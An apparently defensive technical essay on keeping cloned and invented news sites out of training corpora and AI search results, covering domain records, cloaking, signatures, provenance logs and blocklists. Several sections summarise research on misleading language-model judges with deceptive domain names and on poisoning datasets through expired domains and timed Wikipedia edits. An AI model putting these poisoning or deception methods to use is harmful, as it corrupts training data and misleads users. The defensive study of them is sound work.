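A domain's owner can also change. Someone registered leparisien[.]re on 1 December 2023 and put a copy of Le Parisien's site there. The newspaper complained four days later, won on 30 January 2024 and received the domain 15 days later. A page crawled from that address in December 2023 is a forgery, but anything Le Parisien has put there since the transfer is genuine. The Süddeutsche Zeitung won sueddeutsche[.]me in the same way in 2022.

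Looking up the present owner of leparisien[.]re would wrongly approve the forged pages once hosted there. A builder who works from old crawls should therefore store dates with each verdict on a domain and compare them with the date of the crawl.

### Registration, certificates and hosting

Registration records show when someone obtained a domain. The domain's age is useful mainly when the site claims to be an established publisher. A month-old domain is suspicious if it carries Der Spiegel's masthead, but one with an unfamiliar masthead may simply belong to a new publisher.

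Registration dates are more informative when an auditor compares many domains. Nine of the clone domains in Qurium's report were registered on 12 and 13 September 2022, and together they imitated seven German news outlets. No publisher has an honest reason to register six competitors' names in two days. DomainTools found two such bursts in its set of 48 domains, one in mid-2022 and the other in September 2024.

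Name servers, the machines that tell browsers where to find a site, can also link domains to each other. Qurium lists the name servers for more than 50 domains. More than half of the domains used the same pair, including clones of Der Spiegel, the Guardian and the Italian news agency ANSA, and four pairs served all but one. DomainTools considers shared name servers stronger evidence than shared IP addresses, which change more often. Unrelated customers of a large provider can also share a pair, so a match should count only alongside other evidence.

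A site needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the authorities that issue certificates record them in public logs. A certificate shows that whoever requested it controlled the domain, but it doesn't show that they publish the newspaper the site claims to be, so spiegel[.]ltd could have had a valid one.

Qurium used certificates to find where the clones were hosted. The first clones it examined were behind Cloudflare, a service that relays traffic and hides the address of the server hosting a site. That server presented its own certificate naming bild[.]asia, so Qurium found it by searching the whole internet for such certificates. Qurium then repeated the search for other domains and found that a handful of companies hosted all the clones.

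Logs can also give early warning. DomainTools recommends watching them for names that fit the campaign's patterns, because operators who automate registration often request certificates soon afterwards. Whoever runs a search index could then block a clone before crawling it. The warning comes too late for someone filtering a corpus from 2022, but the date in the log is still useful evidence.

Hosting had become a weaker clue by 2026. The 48 domains that DomainTools studied resolved to 34 IP addresses, many belonging to Cloudflare and some to Google's cloud. The domains' owners had used several registrars and almost always hidden their names behind privacy services. DomainTools found no concentration in Russian networks. Blocking the Cloudflare addresses would be a mistake because many legitimate sites share them.

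### Comparing the page with its address

In the last check, the software uses the page's logo, title, copyright line and legal notice to identify the claimed publisher, then checks whether that publisher owns the domain. Chiba and colleagues cite two tools that do something similar for fake login pages. PhishIntention uses vision models to examine the page's appearance and interacts with the page to see whether it collects passwords. PhishLLM prompts a language model for the brand's domain, then checks the answer through web search.

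Newspapers are harder to check than login pages because many legitimate pages name another publisher. A local paper prints agency reports, a blog quotes the Guardian, and a library archives old front pages. A publisher's name in the site's title or copyright line should therefore count for much more than the same name in a byline. Qurium also found that the clones' code loaded files from the real newspapers' servers. A check for this has to run on the original page, before text extraction removes the code.

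The check also has to run on the page that readers saw. Qurium found that the clones' front pages redirected visitors to the real newspaper, so an auditor who typed in a clone's bare domain would arrive at the genuine site and might conclude that the clone was a harmless spare domain. The forged articles were at longer addresses, which the campaign spread through Facebook and Twitter.

Those longer addresses also led to different pages depending on the visitor's location. When Qurium requested one at tagesspiegel[.]ltd from a German connection, the server redirected the request to a forged article on a clone of Neues Deutschland. From outside Germany, the same address returned "Old Sultan", a fairy tale collected by the Brothers Grimm. Qurium used cookies and file names to identify the software behind this as Keitaro, a commercial tool that advertisers use to direct and count traffic.

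A server can show different pages to different visitors because it sees each visitor's IP address, from which it can estimate a country, and usually a line of text naming the browser or crawler. Sites also vary their pages for ordinary reasons, such as language, consent notices and paywalls, so a difference alone proves little. A crawler running in an American data centre would probably have stored the Grimm fairy tale instead of the forged article. This would have kept the forgery out of the corpus by luck, but it would also have left an auditor with only a harmless text to inspect. Searching an old crawl for Grimm tales stored under what look like newspaper addresses might therefore help to find these clones.

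To guard against this, a builder should record every redirect and check both the domain where each request began and the one where the article ends up. For suspicious addresses, the builder can fetch the page again from the publisher's home country with an ordinary browser profile and compare the results. Chiba and colleagues cite PhishParrot, which adjusts the crawler's profile to reach pages that phishing sites hide. Fetching every page twice would double the number of fetches in a crawl, so it makes sense only for addresses that an earlier check has flagged. The second fetch also has to happen at the time of the original crawl, because a live visit in 2026 can't show what a server sent to a crawler in 2022.

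### One fake in ten thousand

These checks look less accurate when a builder runs them on the whole web, because nearly all of the web is innocent. Suppose that a corpus covers 100 million domains, of which 10,000 impersonate a publisher. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine domains. It finds 9,500 fakes and raises 999,900 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

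9,500 / (9,500 + 999,900) ≈ 0.9%

If a person needed one minute to check each alarm, the job would take nearly 17,000 hours.

Now suppose the builder first searches titles and copyright lines for the names on the reference list, then excludes the domains that the named publishers are known to own. If 200,000 domains remain, including 9,000 of the fakes, the detector runs only on those 200,000.

| Domains checked | Fakes among them | Genuine domains flagged | Fakes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
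|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million | 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| 200,000 naming a known publisher | 9,000 | 1% | 8,550 | 1,910 | 82% |
| The same 200,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 8,550 | 19,100 | 31% |

The work in the second row would take one person about a month. The third row is probably more realistic, because the search selects the agency customers, archives and fan pages that are easy to mistake for clones. Even so, about one alarm in three would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the whole web.

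Because of this restriction, the check misses the 1,000 fakes whose supposed publishers aren't on the list. Those would mostly be imitations of small papers like the Northport Courier.

A corpus builder could also skip the review and delete everything the detector flags. Losing 1% of genuine domains would matter little to a pipeline that already discards most of the text it collects, so I would not rule it out for training data on volume alone. But the loss would be concentrated among sites with hyphenated names, short names or unusual endings. In a search index, it would remove a million genuine sites from the answers.

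Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a classifier would perform on the whole web. Welch's best model, a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4, classified 98% of a test set correctly. The set had just over 400 domains, some of them synthetic. Only 150 were genuine, so over half were fake, compared with one in 10,000 in the example. Even a perfect score on 150 genuine domains would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 2%, or two million false alarms on the whole web.

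### Language models as judges

A developer could use a language model for the whole check, since it can consider the domain's name, its ending and the claimed brand together. But the model can be misled because the forger wrote the text it evaluates.

In September 2026, Chiba and colleagues measured how models judge domain names that contain statements about their own safety. They took 64 brands, mostly technology and software companies, misspelled each one and added terms such as "not-phishing" or "official". For comparison, they used harmless terms of the same length, such as "not-archived". Five models judged each name separately, under 18 versions of the instructions and in two rounds, producing 622,080 judgments.

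In one setting, the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, raised an alert for 90.2% of the comparison names but only 44.8% of the names containing a denial such as "not-phishing", even though the instructions gave the brand's official domain. The drop of 45.3 percentage points (calculated before rounding) is an average over five denials, and their effects varied widely. "Not-phishing" reduced alerts by 16.4 points, and "not-impersonating" reduced them by 92.2.

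Denials had little effect on other models when the official domain was supplied, reducing alerts by at most 1.4 points for Gemma 3 27B and 5.6 points for gpt-oss-20b. Without the official domain, Gemma's alerts fell by 32.7 points under the same instructions. Words of approval sometimes increased alerts, which a forger would not want. When Llama had no official domain to compare with, terms such as "official" raised its alerts from 32.3% to 98.0%.

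Chiba and colleagues tried changing the input format by splitting each name into labelled parts, but this did not reliably remove the effect. For Llama, it removed the effect when the denial was in a subdomain, but only reduced it to 19.8 points when the denial was in the registrable domain. For Gemma 3 12B, the effect in the registrable domain grew from 23.8 to 51.9 points. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, flagged between 16% and 78% of the brands' genuine domains when it received them as plain names, which would make it useless at the scale of the web.

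The test gave the models only names, without pages or registration records, and none of the five models is among the strongest now available, so the exact figures won't apply to other systems. Developers have good reason to repeat the test with their own model and instructions, because results differed between models.

Earlier tests used whole links. In *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent recommend a deceptive link and another judge its risk. They tried eleven kinds of deception ten times each, first without a defence and then with each of three general-purpose defences. With GPT-4o-mini, the links got through 50.9% of the time without a defence. Two defences raised the rate to over 80%, and the third lowered it by less than four percentage points. The average across all four conditions was 66.1%.

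Misspelled domain names fooled the model most often, in about 86% of trials. Names with a foreign lookalike letter fooled it in 60%, and links with a real brand in a subdomain in only 17.5%. Each kind of link had forty trials, so small differences could be chance, but the gap between 86% and 17.5% is too large for that. Edit distance finds the misspelled names with very little computation.

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of the same weakness. It contains 61,845 disguised addresses for ten situations, one of them daily news. The researchers took the addresses of real malicious sites and changed only the subdomain, the path or the parameters (the text after a question mark), leaving the registrable domain unchanged. Twelve models, warned to look out for attacks, then had to accept or reject the links. Attack success rates ranged from 32.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo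 to 99.9% for Mixtral 8x7B.

When a set of disguises worked less than 10% of the time on a model, the researchers had another model improve the disguises and tested again. Before those improvements, GPT-3.5 Turbo had accepted about 14% of the links. The benchmark tests these models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, on disguises developed against them, which is harsher than testing them on a random sample of bad links. Links that imitated a known site succeeded 60.9% of the time, and those with a reassuring phrase succeeded 71.5% of the time.

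The same study fine-tuned an old, small model, Llama 2 7B, on 280 labelled addresses to act as a filter. Acceptance of bad links fell from 94% to zero in the news situation, but the filter still accepted 61% in the music situation. Anyone building such a filter would first have to measure how many genuine addresses it rejects, because a model that rejected every link would also accept no bad ones.

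None of these attacks on the model's judgment would work against code that simply compares the domain with the publisher's list. Every address in *MalURLBench* has a registrable domain that no reputable publisher owns, and a few lines of code can establish that, however reassuring the rest of the address looks. Code should therefore decide whether a domain is on the list. A language model can help with questions that code handles badly, such as whether a page poses as the Guardian or merely quotes it, but its answer should never overrule a failed ownership check.

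### Outlets with no original

Invented outlets, such as the fictional Northport Evening Ledger, pass all of these comparisons because there is no real publisher to compare them with. If a model is used to check whether the domain belongs to the Northport Evening Ledger, the correct result is yes.

The remaining evidence is that many outlets have one operator. DomainTools' set included invented outlets such as avisindependent[.]eu and shadowwatch[.]us alongside the clones, and someone who had identified the clones could have followed shared records to the invented outlets. The network of local papers that NPR investigated had no clones to start from, but its operator had registered 36 of the 37 domains within eight minutes.

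Registration times are more useful for confirming that sites are connected than for finding connected sites. Unrelated people register a great many domains in any eight-minute period, so an auditor who began with the registration records would find mostly unrelated sites. It is more practical to begin with sites that share a template or a passage of source code, then check whether their registration times, name servers and certificates also match. Each additional match makes coincidence less likely, provided the matches are independent. Two sites may share a template, a host and a pair of name servers simply because the same web designer built them.

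Domains with a common owner aren't necessarily deceptive. A legitimate newspaper group may register domains for dozens of local titles in one afternoon and run them all on the same software. Its records would look much like those of a fake network, so the auditor has to open the sites and check whether they name their owner. Searching for batches of related domains also misses a forger who runs only one invented paper.

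## Verifying and recording where a document came from

Matching a domain to its publisher establishes who controls an address, but not who wrote the text a corpus has stored under it. Builders can use three kinds of cryptographic evidence, each of which is easy to overinterpret. A TLS certificate shows that a server controls a domain. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued a text. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone first computed the hash.

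### One cloned article, three checks

The clone of the Northport Courier at northportcourier-news.example, which carries the false bridge story, can have a valid certificate because the forger controls that address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, obtained certificates for lapsed domains they had bought for their research. Some certificates also name an organisation whose legal identity the issuing authority has checked, but many genuine news sites use basic certificates without this information, so a basic certificate is not evidence that a site is fake.

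A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the builder hashes the bridge story on the day of the crawl and gets the same string a year later, the stored copy is exactly what the clone's server sent, but the story is still a forgery. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from cyber security agencies in eight countries, warns that such checks verify data only against its source and miss any changes made before publication.

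A publisher signs an article with a private key, a secret number that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The forger doesn't have the Courier's private key, so they can't sign the bridge story as the Courier. But they could sign it with another key, and software would correctly report that signature as valid. A pipeline therefore has to compare the signer's name with the publisher named on the page.

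| Check | False bridge story on the clone | True article copied from the Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Valid for the clone's address | Valid for the clone's address |
| Courier's signature | Missing | Valid if the forger copied the signed file whole |
| Hash from the day of the crawl | Matches | Matches |

The last column correctly shows a valid signature, because the Courier did write that article. But the signature should not count in favour of the site or the unsigned story next to the article.

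### How a publisher signs an article

The best-known system for signing published material is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the credentials help people understand where a file came from and whether anyone has altered key information about it. At the Courier, signing would work like this:

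1. The Courier creates a private and a public key. An authority checks the newspaper's identity and issues a signing certificate that ties the public key to its name. This is separate from the website's TLS certificate.
2. When an editor publishes an article, the software writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them contains the file's hash, calculated without the bytes where the credential itself will go.
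3. The software lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with the private key. It can also obtain a time-stamp from an outside service.
4. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. The software puts the manifest in the file or, as C2PA also allows, in a separate repository.

To check the article, a crawler would find the manifest, recompute the hash, verify the signature with the public key, and confirm that an authority its operator trusts issued the signing certificate. The time-stamp matters for old crawls because it shows that the certificate was valid when the Courier signed, even if it has since expired.

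C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the signer's identity, but does not establish whether the signer is honest or accurate. A credential can show that provenance data is well-formed and free from tampering, but not that it is true (C2PA, 2025). If a newspaper signs a false story, the signature is still valid.

### Signatures on text

The standard is best known for its use in photographs and video, and C2PA only recently extended it to plain text documents, in version 2.3. Version 2.4 defines three ways of attaching a manifest to text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts them into practice. Encypher sells signing services and helped write the text specification, so it has an interest in the method's success.

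| Format | Where the manifest goes | Likely effect of text extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A script or a link in the page's head | Removes it with the rest of the head |
| Source code, Markdown and similar | A marked block in a comment or at the top of the file | May leave it in as clutter |
| Plain text | Invisible characters after the last word | May keep it or strip it, depending on the cleaning rules |

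The first row matters most for news sites. Extraction removes the manifest and changes the text around it, so a genuine Courier article would fail if the pipeline ran the check on extracted text. The pipeline has to verify the signature on the original page, then pass the result on as a separate field.

The plain-text method uses variation selectors, characters that normally determine which of two forms the preceding character takes. There are 256, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write any manifest as a string of them. The string survives copying and pasting, which would help an auditor find signed paragraphs that a clone had reused. But the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible, according to the documentation of another implementation (Docs.rs, *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*). *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley,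 2026), a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, objects that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules.

The invisible characters also add to a document's size. A hypothetical but plausible manifest of 5,000 bytes would become 5,000 characters and take up nearly 20 kilobytes, more than the text of many news articles. This could cause errors in filters that measure a document's length or its proportion of symbols. If someone pastes two signed passages into one document, Encypher's software reports an error because there is more than one manifest.

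Constable and Hadley suggest that the European Union's AI Act may be driving the work on text, since it requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. If providers use Content Credentials to do this, much of the signed text on the web could be AI output. A builder who treated any signature as a sign of quality would then favour AI output.

### What a missing signature says

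In February 2026 C2PA claimed more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. That figure counts organisations, whether they use the credentials for images, video or text. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes a programme that tests whether products follow the standard, along with a public list of those that pass. Neither the figure nor the list measures the share of news articles that carry a signature, which is probably tiny because support for plain text is so new.

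The 200,000 domains from the earlier example, which name a known publisher and include 9,000 fakes, show why this matters. Before any signature check, 4.5% of them are fake. Suppose that no fake has the named publisher's signature and that a share *a* of the genuine sites sign their articles. Among the unsigned sites, the share that are fake is

9,000 / (9,000 + 191,000 × (1 − a))

If 1% of genuine sites sign their documents, the chance that an unsigned document is fake is still 4.5%, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of impersonation. If 95% sign, the chance rises to 49%. A pipeline that penalised unsigned text today would mostly penalise small publishers and sites whose software accidentally strips credentials.

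But a builder can use signatures before they are widely adopted. If the Courier announces that it has signed every article since March, an unsigned article from April under its name is suspicious. The reference list of publishers' domains is a sensible place to record the date each publisher began signing.

### Taking text from the publisher directly

A builder can avoid most of these questions by getting articles from the publisher instead of the open web. Under a licence, the builder knows who the other party is and receives the articles through an account or private connection that a cloned site can't use. A good feed also gives each article a permanent identifier and sends corrections and withdrawal notices, which a crawler might miss.

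Licences could also bring in the real newspapers that block AI companies' crawlers. But each agreement takes money and negotiation, so builders are likely to start with large publishers in major languages, and the Northport Courier may never get an offer. The reliability of an archive bought from an aggregator also depends on the aggregator's checks, and such checks can fail, as when Scopus listed hijacked journals under genuine titles. A Content Credential does not replace the licence either. C2PA clarified in January 2026 that its specification has no standard assertion about text and data mining.

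Many publishers offer a free public feed of recent articles on their own domain, which can help a builder check a single suspicious story. A feed usually holds only the latest items, so a builder can check last year's stories only if they saved the feed at the time. Even then, an article's absence is weak evidence that the publisher didn't run it, because some feeds leave out whole sections.

Publishers can also declare who they are by putting a trust.txt file, a plain text format from the non-profit JournalList, on their own sites. The Courier could state in its file that it belongs to the Northport Press Association, and the association would list northportcourier.example as a member in its own file. The clone can copy the Courier's statement but can't add itself to the association's file, so the software has to check both. A publisher can also list the other domains it controls, which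 would save a builder some of the work of compiling them by hand.

None of this helps if the press association is fake too, and someone running 171 invented newspapers could easily invent one to vouch for them. The chain of vouching therefore has to end at an organisation the builder already knows from elsewhere.

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started, examines how a newsroom works. The outlet answers questions about its ownership and editorial methods, publishes the answers, and can then have an outside auditor certify them. An audit is more useful than a signature against invented outlets, since an auditor would presumably ask who the reporters are. A cloned site can copy the certification badge, though, so a pipeline should look up the domain in the initiative's own records. Small newspapers may not have the time or money for an audit, so a missing certificate,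 like a missing signature, is uninformative about them.

### When a page changes after a dataset lists it

Knowing who controlled a page when a dataset's makers first saw it isn't enough if users download the page later. An attacker can change the content in between, which Carlini and colleagues called split-view poisoning. The attack affects datasets distributed as lists of addresses, such as LAION-400M, which pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions. Users download the images themselves, and when a listed domain expires, anyone can register it and decide what later users receive.

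In 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. For PubFig, a list of celebrity photographs from 2010, the share was 6.48%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, someone with $1,000 could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images and some domains had expired by then.

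To find out whether anyone still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error to every request for an image, and logged the traffic. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for evidence of earlier poisoning and found none. The dataset they could check most thoroughly had one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was serving adverts.

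These were mostly image datasets, but a list of news articles has the same weakness. If a newspaper's domain lapses, whatever the new owner publishes there would be attributed to the newspaper.

The defence is to put a hash of each item in the list and have the downloader discard anything that doesn't match. This works, but it discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. News pages would match even less often, because their adverts and lists of related stories change all the time. Hashing only the extracted article would avoid this, provided everyone used the same version of the extraction software.

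Carlini and colleagues reported in the 2024 version of their paper that six datasets, including LAION-400M, had published hashes of their images. The researchers had also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the downloads they saw. But the check is optional, and the makers of LAION-400M told them that many users would prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

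### Edits timed before a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, needs control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but many datasets use full copies of the encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation makes twice a month. If a false edit is live when the copying process reaches the article, it stays in that copy. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could time false edits to be live at that moment. Using 18 months of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected account bans and limits on editing speed to keep any real attack well below these figures.

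Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus such as Dolma 3, which was used to train Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the corpus. That is still a very large number of documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred to plant a backdoor.

Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Of the bad edits editors eventually catch, about half are reversed within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so the hold would cut the remaining vandalism to a fifth.

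Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots. *AI Data Security* (2025) still described Wikipedia as vulnerable and recommended both remedies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with the cyber security agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance took its figures from the 2023 research, so it is only weak evidence that nothing had changed.

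### What to record for each document

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so everyone who uses a given release gets the same text and the split-view problem mostly disappears. But its first copy of a page may already be a forgery, and a builder sometimes learns this only after training a model. The builder can then trace the forgery only through records that the pipeline kept while preparing the data.

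| Record | Use when a fake turns up |
|---|---|
| Address requested, every redirect and final address | Finds documents that passed through the fake domain at any point |
| Time of the fetch | Shows who owned the domain then |
| Server's response, including the original page | Preserves the logo, code and signature that extraction removes |
| Hash of the page and hash of the extracted text | The first shows that the stored copy is unchanged, and the second finds identical text elsewhere |
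| Name and version of the extraction software | Lets an auditor reproduce the text |
| Result of the domain and signature checks, with the version of each list | Shows whether the fake passed because a list was out of date |
| Each filter's version, score and decision | Shows which stages let the fake through |
| Addresses of duplicates that the pipeline removed | Shows whether a genuine copy existed |
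| Training runs that used the document, and how often | Identifies the affected models |

Suppose the Courier reports the clone eight months after the crawl. The auditor searches the address fields for northportcourier-news.example and finds 201 articles. A search for the bridge story's text hash finds identical copies on four other sites, but misses any site that reworded the story. The duplicate records show that for 60 of the true articles, the pipeline kept the clone's copy and dropped the Courier's. Deleting everything from the clone's domain would remove those 60 articles, but the auditor has the original addresses and can restore them. The last field shows that one model was trained on the bridge story seven times.

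Common Crawl's archive files already contain the address, time, response and a checksum for each page, so a builder can store a pointer to them instead of another copy. Assuming 500 bytes per document, records for the 38.7 billion documents that reached deduplication in the Olmo 3 pipeline would take about 19 terabytes, a modest amount for an organisation that can process such a crawl. Making sure that every tool passes the document's identifier to the next is harder, because a single step that outputs only text breaks the link between that text and its record.

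The record needs protection too, because someone who can edit it can hide where a document came from. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger, meaning one to which people can add entries but in which they can't change old ones unnoticed. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Changing an old record changes every hash after it. An insider could recalculate them all, so the builder should regularly sign the latest hash and give a copy to someone outside the team. The guidance also says to verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the data. If the builder has to delete a document for legal reasons, the ledger can keep the hash and the reason for deletion without the text.

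The NSA, but not CISA, signed a later set of recommendations published in March 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists what the guidance adds to an earlier Australian version, including quarantining outside data and testing it before use. The guidance itself, in NCSC-NZ's copy, describes full tracking of a dataset's changes since its creation as still in development. Quarantine is a sensible precaution against malware or crude tampering, but a fluent fake news article would probably pass an automated scan.

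The 2025 guidance has least to offer on crawled text. The NSA and its partners accept that there is no trusted original to hash, and they advise organisations that can't vet crawled data properly not to use it for now. For everyone else they suggest consensus, such as trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. For news, this check would accept stories from the Dougan network, whose sites repeated dozens of one another's stories, and reject a true report that only the Courier had. A builder who uses consensus should at least count independent owners instead of websites, which again requires finding out who owns each site.

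## Choosing which domains to allow and which to block

A builder can check who owns a few thousand domains, but a large crawl covers millions, so the builder also needs a rule for domains that nobody has checked. A blocklist lets in unchecked domains, such as the month-old clone of the Northport Courier, while an allowlist keeps them out.

Suppose two reporters who lost their jobs at the Courier start their own paper, the Northport Lantern, in the same month. The allowlist keeps the Lantern out too, until someone adds it. A list's compiler is least likely to know about small and new publishers, which may be the only ones covering their town. A search restricted to well-known newspapers may find nothing about a city council candidate, so an allowlist does nothing to fill data voids. Users won't like an empty result, but it is usually better than an answer from a fake newspaper.

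Someone has to discover a fake site before anyone can add it to a blocklist, so a blocklist always lags behind new fakes. The 37 sites that NPR investigated went up on September 15, and NPR's report appeared in October. A search engine that waited for the report before blocking the sites would have shown them in its results for at least two weeks of an election campaign.

The choice between an allowlist and a blocklist depends on how much text the system needs. An allowlist of 3,000 news sites with 100,000 articles each would yield 300 million documents, about 3% of the 9.7 billion left after deduplication in the Olmo 3 pipeline. Few builders would give up the other 97%, which is why large pretraining corpora rely on blocklists. A search tool needs only a few good pages for each answer, so an allowlist can work, at least on subjects such as medicine where good sources are plentiful.

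A builder can also apply the allowlist only to pages that claim to come from a listed publisher, and admit the rest. This blocks the clone and admits the Lantern, but invented outlets still get through.

### What the blocklists in open corpora contain

Several open corpora use a list of websites that was first compiled to control internet access in schools and universities. Fabrice Prigent maintains it at a university in Toulouse. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a version of the OSCAR corpus, explains that the list is divided by theme into sections such as adult sites, gambling and blogs. People and automated programs both contribute entries, and Prigent updates the list two or three times a week. The adult section had about 3.7 million records at the time.

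RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus, used ten sections of the Toulouse list, which had about 4.6 million entries in total, 98.9% of them adult sites. The only section that concerns impersonation covers phishing and malware, and it had 42,445 entries, or 0.9%. The cloned shops that ChatGPT linked to might qualify for that section because they stole payment details. A cloned newspaper built only to make readers believe an article probably would not, and none of the ten sections covers false news.

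Even the narrow blocklist used for RefinedWeb blocked sites it shouldn't have. In a test on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million. A manual check of every entry with more than 4,000 matches found fewer than 100 harmless domains, but these included blogging platforms and popular culture news sites with thousands of pages each, so they accounted for a significant part of the pages the list had removed. Checking the entries with the most matches first takes little effort and works for auditing any blocklist.

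Blocklists can include domains that their makers trust. RefinedWeb's builders also blocked Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, a repository of research papers, because they expected others to combine RefinedWeb with corpora that already contained those sites. Anyone who copied the full list to exclude bad sources would exclude these three sites too.

Later corpora inherited the approach. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus in many languages, reports that its pipeline starts with the URL filter from the English FineWeb corpus, a blocklist for adult content. The builders adapted the later filters and deduplication to other languages, but the URL filter was still meant only to block adult content. Most of the Doppelganger clones imitated German and other European newspapers, so the clones' text would end up in a corpus like this one.

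The URL filter in the Olmo 3 pipeline uses banned words from the RefinedWeb and FineWeb lists. It removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the total, and took less than 2% of the processing time for its stage. That stage cost about $11,300, so the filter's share was roughly $190. Adding ten thousand impersonating domains to such a list would barely change the cost. Finding them is the expensive part, but investigators have already done this for many Doppelganger clones. Each entry needs dates, because a permanent entry for leparisien[.]re would now block the real Le Parisien.

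### The filters in commercial search tools

A developer who relies on another company's search engine can't edit its index, but can usually send a list of domains to allow or block with each request. Anthropic's *Server tools*, the documentation for tools that its Claude models can use, sets out the matching rules. An entry for example.com also covers every subdomain, while an entry for docs.example.com covers only that subdomain. The system returns an error for any entry with a wildcard in the domain itself, such as *.example.com.

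The web search tool accepts entries that include a path, so example.com/blog matches every page under that path. The web fetch tool, which retrieves a whole page, compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. This mistake is easy to miss on a blocklist because the entry blocks nothing, but easy to notice on an allowlist because the tool refuses pages the developer wanted. A developer who blocked the Courier's paid articles at northportcourier.example/sponsored would keep them out of the search results, but Claude could still fetch one through a link on another page.

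An earlier Anthropic page, from 2025 when the fetch tool was in beta, listed paths as supported. Either the tool or its documentation has changed since, so filters based on the old page need retesting. On the same page, Anthropic warned that a domain containing a Cyrillic "а" could get past a filter while looking identical to the real name. It recommended using plain English letters in the lists, testing with lookalike names and regularly auditing for suspicious characters.

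Anthropic's tools accept an allowlist or a blocklist in one request, but not both. A developer who trusts a university, but not the subdomain where students put their own pages, therefore can't allow the university's domain and block that subdomain. They have to allow the trustworthy subdomains one by one, and remember to add new ones.

OpenAI's *Web search* describes a similar filter, which also includes subdomains and accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. The Dougan network alone would exceed the blocklist limit. OpenAI's sample code sets both lists, but the blocklist has no effect because the allowlist already excludes the three blocked sites. Setting both would be useful for blocking one subdomain of an allowed site, but this would need testing.

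OpenAI's older search tool for developers, web_search_preview, doesn't support domain filters. In the settings for agents, searches are unfiltered if the developer leaves out the list of allowed domains, according to OpenAI's *web search* page.

Filters may be worth checking even when the settings are correct. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, reported that blocked domains had appeared in 13 of 213 cases, or 6%. Another user suggested possible causes, such as inconsistent enforcement or a mismatch in how the system writes host names, but nobody in the discussion had established the cause. One user's count is weak evidence about the service as a whole, but other developers can easily repeat the test. OpenAI's tool can return the address of every page the model consulted, including those it didn't cite, and a few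 lines of code can compare these addresses with the developer's list. This comparison also gets around the limit of 100, because the developer's own list can be any length. However, it happens after the model has read the pages, so the developer has to discard any affected answer and run the request again.

### How a matching rule admits a fake

Developers who write their own filter have to decide what counts as a match. Suppose the allowlist contains northportcourier.example. The table compares three rules.

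| Address | Who controls it | Address contains the entry | Domain name ends with the entry | Registrable domain equals the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www.northportcourier.example | The Courier | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| northportcourier.example.readtoday.test | A stranger | Admitted | Refused | Refused |
| readtoday.test/northportcourier.example | A stranger | Admitted | Refused | Refused |
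| notnorthportcourier.example | A stranger | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |
| northportcourier-news.example | The forger | Refused | Refused | Refused |

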